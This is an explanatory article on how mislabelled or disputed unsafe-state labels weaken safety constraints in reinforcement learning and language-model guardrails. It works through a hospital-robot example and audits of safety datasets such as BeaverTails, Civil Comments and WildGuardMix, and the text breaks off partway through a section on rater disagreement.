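# How wrong and disputed labels of unsafe states weaken safety constraints in AI

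## What is an unsafe-state label, and how does a constraint use it?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions, and the system adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the system must stay within as it does so. Engineers apply it to robots and vehicles, and more recently to language models, the programs behind chatbots.

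An unsafe-state label is a judgement, by a person or a model, that a state, action or output is safe or unsafe. A safety constraint is a limit that the system must respect while it pursues reward, such as never entering an unsafe state. Such a constraint needs some record of what is dangerous, and unsafe-state labels make up much of that record. The constraint can be no better than these labels, which may be wrong, missing or disputed.

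### From a label to a cost

Take a robot that carries medicine along one floor of a hospital. Its map divides the floor into 100 square cells. A technician has labelled the five cells along the top of an open staircase as unsafe.

The robot's *state* is the information needed to choose its next move. In this example, the state is the cell the robot occupies, though a real robot's state would also include its speed. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to results. In this example, the robot earns 10 points for delivering by the short route, which crosses one of the stair cells, and 8 points for delivering by the longer route around them.

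The *cost* is a second number that tracks only danger, and the rule that assigns it is the cost function. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give the simplest way to turn a label into a cost, which is to assign 1 whenever the system is in a state from the unsafe set and 0 otherwise.

Together these pieces make up a constrained Markov decision process, the most common mathematical form of the problem. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history.) The designers look for the policy π that solves

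maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost and E is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The limit d is the budget for danger.

In the hospital example, we ignore the discount and set d at 0.1 per trip, so the robot may enter an unsafe cell once every ten trips on average. Its best policy is to take the shortcut on one trip in ten and the detour otherwise, which earns an average of 8.2 points. A constraint of this form therefore allows some unsafe behaviour by design, and a policy that never entered an unsafe cell would earn less.

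Designers could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward when the agent enters an unsafe state, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against relying on this. An agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if doing so leads to enough reward, or if the designers set the penalty too low. With a separate cost, designers can limit the danger directly and don't have to guess how many points to deduct for it.

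### The multiplier as a price

Somebody or something still has to find that exchange rate, and in most practical methods it is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. It is a price on cost, in points of reward per unit. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the amount by which average cost exceeds d. After each round of trips, the training program also updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

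where η sets the size of the step. While the robot exceeds its budget the price goes up, and once the robot is inside the budget the price comes down again, though never below zero.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.5 and the robot always picks the route worth more points at the current λ. The shortcut is worth 10 − λ points and the detour 8. At first the robot takes the shortcut on every trip, so its average cost is 1 and λ rises by 0.45 a round. After five rounds λ is 2.25, the shortcut is worth only 7.75, and the robot switches to the detour. Cost drops to zero and λ falls by 0.05 a round until it is below 2, when the robot switches back to the shortcut. From then on, the robot spends about one round in ten on the shortcut. Its long-run average cost matches the limit, but it makes the crossing on every trip in one round and then on none for the next nine.

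This oscillation is a known weakness of the method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the multiplier lagging behind changes in the policy, so that it is too low for a while and then overshoots. The textbook adds that a policy may break the limit during training while the multiplier is still adapting.

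λ depends on average cost, which counts only entries into cells labelled unsafe. If the technician had labelled a stair cell safe, the robot could cross it on every trip and λ would stay at zero.

### Average limits, state-by-state bans and filters

The hospital's budget of 0.1 limits average cost. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a limit covers the total for a whole run, so an agent can violate safety at particular steps and still stay under it. That may be acceptable for late deliveries or radio interference, but it is harder to accept when the unsafe state is a staircase.

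A ban on every unsafe state removes the allowance. The robot must stay off the labelled cells at every step, with probability one, so it always takes the detour. The ban amounts to an average limit with d set to zero, because cost is never negative and its average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. Wachi and colleagues note that more safety usually means less reward.

Bans also complicate the choice of multipliers, which set how heavily violations are penalized. Each state now has its own constraint and in principle needs its own multiplier, but a robot that moves through continuous space has infinitely many states. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs its multiplier. They argue that using a single multiplier for all states tends to make a policy too cautious where there is no danger and still unsafe where there is.

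A constraint can also limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during a run, which falls between the average limit and the outright ban. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is not equivalent to limiting the average. Suppose the robot stalls on a stair cell for 20 time steps on one trip in a hundred and avoids unsafe cells on all other trips. Its average cost is 0.2 per trip, twice the budget, but its chance of entering an unsafe cell is only 1%, well within a probability limit of 5%. A cap on the undiscounted average does, however, also cap the probability, because the chance of at least one violation can never exceed the average number of violations.

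A filter leaves the policy unchanged and checks each action just before the robot carries it out. If the policy proposes a move onto a stair cell, the filter rejects the move or replaces it with the closest permitted one. Researchers also call a filter a shield, or a blocker when it mainly vetoes actions. A person can also veto actions, as in the Atari experiments of William Saunders and colleagues (2018), who then trained a blocker to take over. For a language model, the filter is a classifier that stops a harmful reply before the user sees it. Language models can also be subject to average limits. Safe RLHF, a training method from 2023, rewards helpful replies while keeping the average of a learned cost for harmful replies below a limit.

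If the policy proposes "north" during training and the filter changes the move to "east", the training program must record "east". Otherwise, as the textbook explains, it credits the outcome to an action the robot never took, and the robot learns that driving north toward the staircase is harmless.

The label "unsafe" has to cover more than the accident itself. A robot two cells from the stairs has not fallen yet, but if it is moving too fast to brake, no filter can prevent the fall. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, therefore count a state as safe only if it belongs to a failure-free set in which the controller can keep the system indefinitely. Labelling a state by this standard requires predicting what the robot can still do, which is harder than recognising a staircase.

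### Why label at all?

An engineer could write a staircase into the map as a rule because it does not move. Many hazards are harder to write as rules. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes as examples. A formula for either would have to account for every car and pedestrian nearby, and even a good formula might take a lot of computation at each step of a detailed simulation. Yang and Sibai's example is tailgating. Harmful advice is at least as hard to define with a rule. Whether a reply about a drug dose is dangerous depends on who is asking, what they already take and what the reply leaves out, and a list of forbidden words captures none of this.

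Rules written in advance can also be bad. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that experts see only part of a changing environment, so their constraints may be overly cautious or miss real risks. People can often recognise danger in a particular case without being able to define it, and labelling uses that ability.

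Most schemes ask for a safe-or-unsafe answer. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) argue in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that people find this more natural than giving a number. Their running example is a cleaning robot that must keep off stairs and electrical cords. Schemes differ in how much behaviour each label covers. Bennett and colleagues ask about a single action in a single state, Yifru and Baheri have an expert label whole runs, and Chirra and colleagues mostly use stretches of a run, which the evaluator marks unsafe if anything unsafe happens in them.

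A neural network can then generalise from the labelled cases to new ones. In Chirra and colleagues' method, the network estimates the probability that a given action in a given state is safe, and assigns a cost of 1 if the estimate is below one half. A cost function that a network learns from labels is called a cost model. The constraint then works as it does in the hospital example, including the multiplier, except that nobody has looked at most of the states the model assigns costs to.

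### Wrong, missing and contested labels

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and sensor failures as causes of wrong labels. Suppose the technician labels the hospital floor again, but in a hurry and from photographs. A shadow hides one of the stair cells, and a dark floor mat makes two harmless cells look like a drop.

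| | Labelled safe | Labelled unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe cells | 93 | 2 | 95 |
| Truly unsafe cells | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The hidden stair cell has a *false-safe* label because it is unsafe but the map marks it safe. The two cells under the mat have the opposite error, a *false-unsafe* label. It makes sense to count the two errors separately because a false-unsafe label may send the robot on a needless detour, while a false-safe label may lead it to fall down the stairs.

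The two *flip rates* measure how often safe and unsafe cases are mislabelled. α is the share of safe cases labelled unsafe, here 2 out of 95, or about 2%. β is the share of unsafe cases labelled safe, here 1 out of 5, or 20%. *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017) defines the same two rates with different symbols, also as fractions of each true class rather than of the whole dataset. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly unsafe, here 5%.

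When the base rate is low, overall accuracy is a poor measure of safety. The technician labelled 97 out of 100 cells correctly but missed a fifth of the unsafe ones. Someone who labelled the entire floor safe without looking would be 95% accurate but would miss every unsafe cell, a β of 100%.

A single α and a single β fully describe the errors only if the chance of a wrong label depends solely on whether a cell is safe or unsafe, which researchers call class-conditional noise. Shadows and floor mats violate this condition. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyse the more realistic case of instance-dependent noise, in which error rates also vary within each class. They expect human labellers to make the most errors on intrinsically hard cases. For a safety constraint, these are often at the edge of the unsafe region,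 where the robot most needs correct labels.

There can also be too few labels. Suppose the hospital opens a new wing of 40 cells, none of them labelled. A default cost of 0 would treat the whole wing as safe, and a default of 1 would close it. In Bennett and colleagues' cautious approach, the software considers every safety rule that fits the labels so far, and the robot may act only where all those rules classify the action as safe. Where they disagree, the robot must wait for a label, so it needs at least one fallback that is known to be safe, such as standing still. With yes-or-no labels, the rules disagree about many actions, because a "safe" label doesn't show how close the danger was.

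People can contest a label even when they agree on the facts. Outside one ward, elderly patients practise walking with frames. Two experienced nurses know the robot's speed, braking distance and record. One labels the corridor unsafe because a startled patient could fall. The other labels it safe because the risk is small and the ward needs its medicine quickly. Neither has misread a photograph, and a better photograph would not resolve their disagreement. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of safety are often subjective and vary with individual preference. The textbook lists preference ambiguity as a problem distinct from label noise, although it also counts disagreement between annotators as noise, and the two are easy to confuse.

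This distinction affects measurement because α and β are defined only when there is a true answer to check each label against. There is no agreed answer for the corridor outside the ward. An analyst can still compute flip rates against the nurses' majority vote, but those rates measure disagreement with the majority. The analyst also cannot always tell a nurse's mistake from a disagreement between nurses, because both can produce one "safe" and one "unsafe" label for the same cell.

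## How many safety labels are wrong?

In published audits of safety data, the estimated share of wrong labels ranges from about 2% to 28%. The datasets differ in quality, but much of the variation comes from how auditors decide that a label is wrong. No dataset comes with a set of known correct labels, so auditors compare each label with the labels of similar items, a second person's judgement or a model's judgement, any of which can also be wrong.

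### An audit of eleven datasets

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues checked 11 sets of labels that developers can use to train harmless language models. Seven come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments that people rated for toxicity, threats, insults and four other faults. The other four contain conversations with chatbots: BeaverTails and SafeRLHF from Peking University, and Harmless and Red-Team from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers estimated that getting ten human judgements on every Civil Comments label would cost about two million dollars, so they used an algorithm to look for errors.

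The algorithm first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds each text's two nearest neighbours and assumes that all three have the same true label. If that holds, any disagreement among the three recorded labels must come from labelling errors, and the amount of disagreement reveals the flip rates. With p as the base rate, and α and β as before, the chances of seeing one, two or three "unsafe" labels are:

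P(one given label is "unsafe") = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

P(two neighbours are both "unsafe") = p(1 − β)² + (1 − p)α²

P(all three are "unsafe") = p(1 − β)³ + (1 − p)α³

The algorithm counts how often each pattern occurs in the data, which gives three equations with three unknowns. Suppose half of all items are truly unsafe. With perfect labels, two neighbours would both be labelled "unsafe" 50% of the time. If α and β are both 10%, that falls to 41%.

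The algorithm uses the flip rates to estimate how many "safe" and how many "unsafe" labels are wrong. It flags that many of each, starting with the labels that agree least with their neighbours, and then switches them.

"Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility" flagged and changed an average of 6.16% of labels. The rate ranged from 2.22% for obscenity in Civil Comments to 15.11% for Anthropic's Harmless data. It was 12.36% for the Red-Team data, 6.96% for BeaverTails and 4.46% for SafeRLHF.

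Some of the algorithm's label changes are plainly right. In BeaverTails, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the chatbot answers that there is no legal way to do it. The algorithm changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In SafeRLHF, it changed the label of a reply that lists insults for French people from "safe" to "unsafe". In another published example, it changed the label of a reply about vaccines and autism from "unsafe" to "safe", but the original label looks better. The reply attributes the supposed link to mercury and formaldehyde in vaccines before adding that no proven evidence supports it.

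The algorithm's main weakness is its assumption that neighbouring texts have the same true label. Two replies to the same dangerous question can use almost the same words even though one helps and the other refuses. If they end up as neighbours, the algorithm treats a real difference as a labelling error. It also assumes class-conditional noise, at least within each group of similar texts.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that in BeaverTails, 15.4% of safe items are labeled "unsafe" (α) and 11.1% of unsafe items are labeled "safe" (β). These estimates put the overall share of wrong labels between 11% and 15%, whatever the proportion of unsafe items. That is about twice the share of labels that the algorithm changed. They describe their cleaning as conservative, and they estimate that α is still 8.2% and β still 7.0% after it.

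The estimates for toxicity in Civil Comments can't be right for the dataset as a whole. They put α at 29.7% and β at 22.7%, which would mean that 29.7% of harmless comments and 77.3% of toxic ones are labeled toxic. At least 29.7% of all comments would then have that label, but only 14% do.

### What human reviewers made of the flags

Zhu and colleagues also had in-house reviewers relabel 2,000 comments from the toxicity data. Half were a random sample of the comments that the algorithm had flagged, and half a random sample of the rest. This is how the reviewers judged the 1,000 flagged comments:

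| Algorithm's change | Reviewers said toxic | Reviewers said non-toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic to toxic | 342 | 561 | 903 |
| Toxic to non-toxic | 24 | 73 | 97 |

The reviewers agreed with 415 of the 1,000 changes. In the other 585, they judged the original label correct and the algorithm's replacement wrong. Automatic cleaning therefore left this dataset with slightly more errors than before.

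The algorithm did change the kind of error, though. Among these 1,000 comments, it removed 342 false-safe labels and added only 24, but it removed 73 false-unsafe labels and added 561. A developer who mainly fears missed toxicity might accept more false-unsafe labels, even though the classifier would then block more harmless comments.

Among the 1,000 unflagged comments, the reviewers found another 189 errors. That makes 604 in all, of which the algorithm had caught 415, and Zhu and colleagues report this as a hit rate of 68.7%. But half of the comments in this sample were flagged ones, while in the full dataset the algorithm flagged fewer than one in twenty. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives a very different picture. For every 100,000 comments:

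| | Comments | Share disputed by reviewers | Disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,820 | 41.5% | about 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 95,180 | 18.9% | about 18,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 20.0% | about 20,000 |

The reviewers would dispute about 20% of all toxicity labels, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The algorithm finds about a tenth of those disputed labels. A flag still roughly doubles the chance that a reviewer will dispute the label, so flags help people decide what to reread first.

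The algorithm did much better in a smaller check by the same auditors. A human annotator relabelled 200 items from each of three datasets after reading answers and explanations from two versions of ChatGPT. Measured against the new labels, the original labels were 91.0% accurate for comment toxicity, 89.3% for BeaverTails and 91.5% for SafeRLHF. Cleaning raised all three figures to between 95% and 97%.

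The two checks are hard to reconcile. In the smaller one, about 9% of the toxicity labels are wrong instead of 20%. The gain from cleaning also implies that more than 90% of the algorithm's changes were right, but the reviewers agreed with fewer than half.

The smaller check is weak evidence about the flags, because a random sample of 200 comments should contain only about ten flagged ones. The measured gain for SafeRLHF is 5.1 percentage points, but the algorithm changed only 4.46% of the labels. A gain that large is impossible across the whole dataset, so it must be due to chance in the sample. The ChatGPT explanations may also have swayed the annotator. The 2,000-comment check is better evidence about the quality of the flags. The gap between overall error rates of 9% and 20% is too large to be chance, and the checkers probably defined "toxic" differently.

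### Errors that come from converting the data

Part of the 20% may come from how ratings were turned into labels rather than from mistakes. Several people rated each Civil Comments item, and the dataset records the share who called it toxic. Zhu and colleagues labelled a comment toxic if that share was at least 0.3. A comment that three out of ten raters called toxic therefore gets a toxic label, and a reviewer who agrees with the other seven will dispute it. The cut-off was only 0.1 for obscenity, insults, threats and some of the other categories.

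But the cut-off can't explain every dispute. Only 14% of comments have the label "toxic", so rejected "toxic" labels can account for at most 14 of the 20 percentage points. The remaining points, at least six, are comments that the reviewers called toxic although fewer than three in ten raters had. Some of these will be close calls too.

Zhu and colleagues calculate that the algorithm saves about 90% of the human work of finding toxic comments mislabelled as non-toxic, assuming such comments make up 3% of the data. If they make up 6%, people reading at random find them twice as often, so the saving falls to about 82%, which is still large.

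Anthropic's Harmless data has a more serious conversion problem. It is part of a collection that Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues also audited in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Raters saw two conversations and chose the less harmful one, without labelling either as safe or unsafe. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the preferred conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". As a result, one conversation is labelled "harmless" even when the chatbot helps with a crime in both, and one is labelled "harmful" even when it politely refuses in both.

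The resulting labels contain almost no information, because the estimated flip rates are both about 50%, the same as tossing a coin. When the auditors kept the pairs whole and checked only whether the rater had picked the right conversation, the algorithm flagged 5.4% instead of 15.11%.

Some of those remaining flags look like real errors. In one, a user asks about spying on Airbnb guests with hidden cameras. In the first reply, the assistant asks whether that wouldn't be illegal and immoral. In the second, it suggests finding out whether the spying needs police permission. The original label marks the first reply as more harmful. Zhu and colleagues concede that ranking two harmful or two safe conversations can be subjective.

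The Red-Team figure of 12.36% has a similar weakness. Raters scored whole conversations for harm on a five-level scale. The auditors reduced the scores to two classes, split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange its conversation's label. In one exchange, the user says only that they need help with a plan, and the chatbot asks what kind. Its label was "harmful", presumably because of what came later.

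Developers who reuse safety data routinely make conversions like these. A rater's answer can be sound for the question asked but become a wrong unsafe-state label when someone uses it to answer a different question.

### Do classifiers improve after cleaning?

Zhu and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, as classifiers on the original labels and again on the cleaned ones. The table gives BERT's F1 score on the comments and its accuracy on the conversations, both in per cent. F1 combines the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

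| Dataset | Test labels of the same kind as the training labels: original → cleaned | Test items where original and cleaned labels agree: original → cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, toxicity | 69.83 → 73.49 | 72.52 → 74.28 |
| Comments, severe toxicity | 7.86 → 46.48 | 8.25 → 26.53 |
| Comments, obscenity | 53.20 → 50.94 | 54.36 → 55.47 |
| BeaverTails | 88.44 → 92.14 | 91.64 → 92.05 |
| SafeRLHF | 86.04 → 91.38 | 90.22 → 91.28 |
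| Harmless (split pairs) | 49.72 → 68.81 | 48.01 → 63.16 |
| Red-Team | 79.26 → 82.13 | 82.12 → 82.88 |

The middle column overstates the benefit of cleaning. The classifier trained on the original labels is scored against test labels that still contain the original errors, so it can lose points for correct answers. The classifier trained on cleaned labels is scored against test labels that the algorithm has also cleaned. Because the algorithm makes labels agree with their neighbours, the cleaned test labels are easier to predict, whether or not they are correct.

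The right-hand column is a fairer comparison because both classifiers are tested on the same items. In that column, the gain shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.4 for BeaverTails and from 5.3 to 1.1 for SafeRLHF. Even this test excludes every item whose label the algorithm flagged as wrong, and many of those items are probably the difficult ones.

Tests against human judgement are more convincing. On the 2,000 comments from the review, training on cleaned labels raised BERT's F1 from 47.3 to 53.9 and GPT-2's from 41.3 to 55.2. The scores rose even though the reviewers had rejected most of the label changes, probably because about nine in ten changes went from "non-toxic" to "toxic". Training on these changes makes a classifier label more comments toxic, which raises F1 if the original classifier was missing a lot of toxic comments.

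### Quality control at BeaverTails

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded how they checked the labels in *BEAVERTAILS* as they came in. They asked 70 full-time workers, selected from about 200 candidates, to judge pairs of a question and a chatbot's answer. Each worker had first scored at least 90% on a test graded against the researchers' own answers.

Ji and colleagues compared samples from each batch of labels with their own standard and rejected every batch for the first two weeks. Workers and researchers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful, and about how a chatbot should discuss topics such as gun control. The researchers then replaced a general question about safety with separate yes-or-no questions about 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. Over two months, agreement between workers and researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, and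 the researchers credit the new questions with about 15 points of improvement.

The researchers accepted a batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels in a sample covering at least a tenth of the batch. They argue that a stricter threshold would have been unrealistic for the labelling company and might have added the researchers' own biases to the data. The rule tolerates up to one disputed label in ten, and it can let through worse batches by chance. With a sample of 100 labels, a batch with 88% true agreement still passes about one time in three.

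The finished data allow a rough cross-check. In the larger release, several workers judged each pair and agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. If every disagreement comes from an error and each worker errs independently at the same rate e, two workers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which gives an e of about 10%. The true rate is higher if workers tend to make the same mistakes, and lower if some disagreements are honest differences of opinion.

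The estimates for BeaverTails all fall between 7% and 15%. The algorithm changed 7% of the labels, the agreement rate suggests 10%, the 200-item check gives 11%, and the estimated flip rates imply between 11% and 15%. These estimates are not fully independent. The larger release contains 333,963 labels for only 99,734 distinct pairs, so if Zhu and colleagues kept the repeats, a text's nearest neighbours were often copies of it labelled by other workers, and the estimated flip rates largely measure disagreement between workers. Still, about one wrong label in ten is a reasonable estimate for a dataset whose makers took unusual care.

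A label counts as wrong here if it conflicts with the BeaverTails guidelines, which contain choices that others might not make. For example, the guidelines classify a chatbot's false account of the events of 6 January 2021 as safe, on the grounds that the mistake has no bearing on safety, law or morality.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent work examines the data used to train guardrails, the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that annotation noise remained in the training data for one family of guardrails, and that the developers used models to relabel the data.

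The highest error figure comes from a sample of hard cases. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) relabelled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used guardrail dataset. They chose prompts that a group of classifiers had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. The new human labels matched the old ones for only 72% of these prompts. Mismatches were most common among adversarial prompts, which are worded to get past safeguards.

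The researchers picked the prompts for their difficulty, so we can't conclude that 28% of WildGuardMix is wrong. The result fits Menon and colleagues' expectation that labellers err most on intrinsically hard cases. The new labels are also uncertain, since Ferrao and colleagues' own annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets, including BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. Three language models from different companies labelled every item, and the researchers accepted any label that all three agreed on. Agreement settled 62% of the items, and human judges decided the other 38%. The models had to agree on the kind of harm as well as on whether the item was safe, so 38% overstates the disagreement about safety.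 This procedure also would not catch an error that all three models share.

When a single model relabels a dataset, it is unclear whether the model or the original labels are wrong where they disagree. According to *Protect* (2025), a project on guardrails for businesses, a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from fail to pass. If the model was right, false-unsafe labels were the main problem in that dataset.

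Human checks of automatic labels have produced widely varying results. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a study of safety training on images and text, three people judged each of 1,000 generated image-caption pairs. The automatic labels matched the majority on 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. *SafeLens* (2026) gives examples from a video guardrail's training data, including one in which the automatic label marked a video with unverified medical claims as safe.

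*ATBench* (2026) presents a collection of records of AI agents using software tools. A manual check of the entire release changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but it corrected 165 finer labels in the unsafe records, such as the source of the risk or how the agent failed. Filters had already removed many obvious errors. The reviewers were project members and revised a label only when the record didn't support it, so they probably kept more labels than people starting from a blank form would have.

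Auditors may also apply a different policy from the original raters. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a health company that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but never make a diagnosis. A dataset that marks all medical advice as unsafe is wrong for that company, even if the raters followed their instructions perfectly. In the same project, three annotators applied one written policy to a set of chatbot replies and reached a kappa of 0.786, well above the 0.55 on Ferrao and colleagues' difficult prompts. The material was different, so the policy may explain only part of the gap.

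### Safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French

All of these estimates need either a second label or someone who can supply one, and for many languages neither is available. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French, treating each language within a dataset separately, which gave 25 parts. They checked where the texts came from, who had labelled them and whether anyone had measured agreement between labellers, but did not look for individual wrong labels.

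Only six of the 25 parts came with a figure for agreement between raters in that language, ranging from 0.13 to 0.75 on kappa or similar scales. For the other 19, users of the data can't make even the rough calculation possible for BeaverTails.

Translation is another source of error. The makers of one dataset used software to translate safety policies from English into Swahili and Hausa, and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policies scored 93.3 and the Hausa policies 66.4, but the makers still released the Hausa version. Onuoha and colleagues found no labelled data for self-harm in Hausa.

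Swahili also has less data than it appears to. Four of the datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, which different teams labelled under different schemes, so a model that does well on two of them has not passed two independent tests.

The lowest agreement figure, 0.13, comes from a Kenyan dataset whose makers recruited local fact-checkers and carefully documented their work. Raters sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, a scale designed for comparing countries. Onuoha and colleagues blame the scale more than the raters, because if trained local people can't agree where a passage belongs, the categories probably don't match distinctions those people share.

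## When raters disagree about safety, is someone mistaken?

Two raters can label the same case differently for at least three reasons, only some of which involve a mistake. Auditors still often treat a second rater's disagreement as a sign of error.

The technician who missed a stair cell because of a shadow made a mistake, and would correct the label after a second look in better light. Suppose two careful technicians label the hospital floor. One marks only the stair cells, and the other also marks the cells beside them because a fast robot couldn't brake in time. Neither would change their labels on a second look, but they would agree once the hospital specified whether "unsafe" includes cells within braking distance of the stairs. A clearer definition would not settle the two nurses' disagreement about the corridor, because they differ over how much risk of a fall is worth accepting for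 faster medicine.

| Cause of disagreement | Does the rater's answer change on a second look? | Does disagreement fall when the definition is sharper? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Yes | No |
| Unclear instructions | No | Yes |
| Differing values or experience | No | No |

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, sort disagreement in much the same way and match each cause to a response. Mistakes in carrying out the task call for training and quality control, ambiguous wording for a better policy, and differing values for deliberation about whose views should count. They add that ambiguity and differing values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy can mean making a value choice.

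Both tests can mislead. A rater who has misunderstood the task will repeat the same wrong answer on a second look. A more precise definition can hide a difference in values. If the hospital rules that any corridor with frail patients is unsafe, both nurses will label it unsafe, including the one who thinks the rule is wrong.

### Noise or information?

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that disagreement among raters carries information that a single "correct" label throws away. They asked raters how two terms in medical sentences were related. When a sentence called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Another sentence said that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The raters split on this one because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. A program that learns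 from one label per sentence would treat the two as equally good examples.

Experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and they sometimes marked a relation because they knew it was true, even though the sentence didn't express it.

Aroyo and Welty also object to detailed guidelines, which in their experience remove disagreement without making the labels better. One set of guidelines told raters to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to escape the chaos in Washington counts as evidence that she is in Washington. Raters who follow the rule will agree on a wrong answer, so less disagreement shows that people can follow a definition, but not that the definition is good.

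This view still leaves room for bad raters. In their scheme, someone who regularly disagrees with the crowd and has no like-minded colleagues counts as unreliable. Identifying such raters takes many labels, though, and in their experiments the spread of answers stabilised only at about 15 raters per sentence. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) also criticise the habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise.

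The case for a single answer starts with the fact that a filter must either block a reply or let it through, even when raters disagree. People also need to know in advance what a rule forbids, which is hard if the verdict depends on who is judging. Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". That may suit the interpretation of sentences, but some dangers, such as falling down a staircase, don't depend on anyone's opinion.

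Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built a dataset with one answer per item. Three workers judged each item that needed a human label, and the researchers used the answer that at least two of them gave. They left out replies that express views on sensitive topics, because people's ideas of what is sensitive vary by region, culture and individual. This avoided disputed labels in that category, but it also left classifiers without examples from an area where people disagree a great deal.

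The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about what to record and the other about what to do. A developer can keep every rating and still choose one action by majority vote or a more cautious rule. But a developer who stores only the majority's answer can't later tell a unanimous case from a two-to-one split.

### One conversation, 104 raters

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) had 252 people in the United States and India judge 1,340 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation had 60 to 104 raters, far more than items in most datasets have. Raters answered 16 to 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "unsafe" answer made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

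The researchers first removed 31 unreliable raters. They flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly, or worked unusually fast or slowly, and then checked each flagged person's answers by hand. This removes some mistakes, but screening for disagreement risks excluding people who sincerely hold a minority view, though the manual check reduces that risk.

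In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

Suppose a dataset had used three raters and a majority vote, as Sun and colleagues did. The chance of at least two "unsafe" votes would be about 63% if the raters came from the whole pool, about 30% if all three were White, and about 78% if all three were Black. The label would depend heavily on which raters were available.

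It isn't obvious that anyone made a mistake. A rater who skimmed past the word "lynching" would have made one. But two others may have read the instructions differently, one judging only the words of the reply, which are harmless on their own, and the other judging it as an answer to the user. Homan and colleagues suggest that the racial gap reflects generations of violence against Black Americans, which would make it a difference in experience. That isn't quite the same as a difference in values, because a rater who had never heard of a lynching tree might change their answer after a short explanation without changing their values.

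The percentages alone can't separate these possibilities. They are also imprecise because each group is small. A rough 95% interval for the 34-percentage-point gap runs from 7 to 60. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration, so its gap may not be typical.

### What the multilevel model adds

Raw group averages can mislead in several ways. A strict person is strict in hundreds of ratings, so those ratings don't count as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence. Racial groups in the sample may differ in age, gender or education, and some raters saw more harmful conversations than others. Homan and colleagues used a Bayesian multilevel model to estimate these influences together. In simplified form:

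tendency to answer "unsafe" = baseline + strictness of this rater + riskiness of this conversation + effects of the rater's groups

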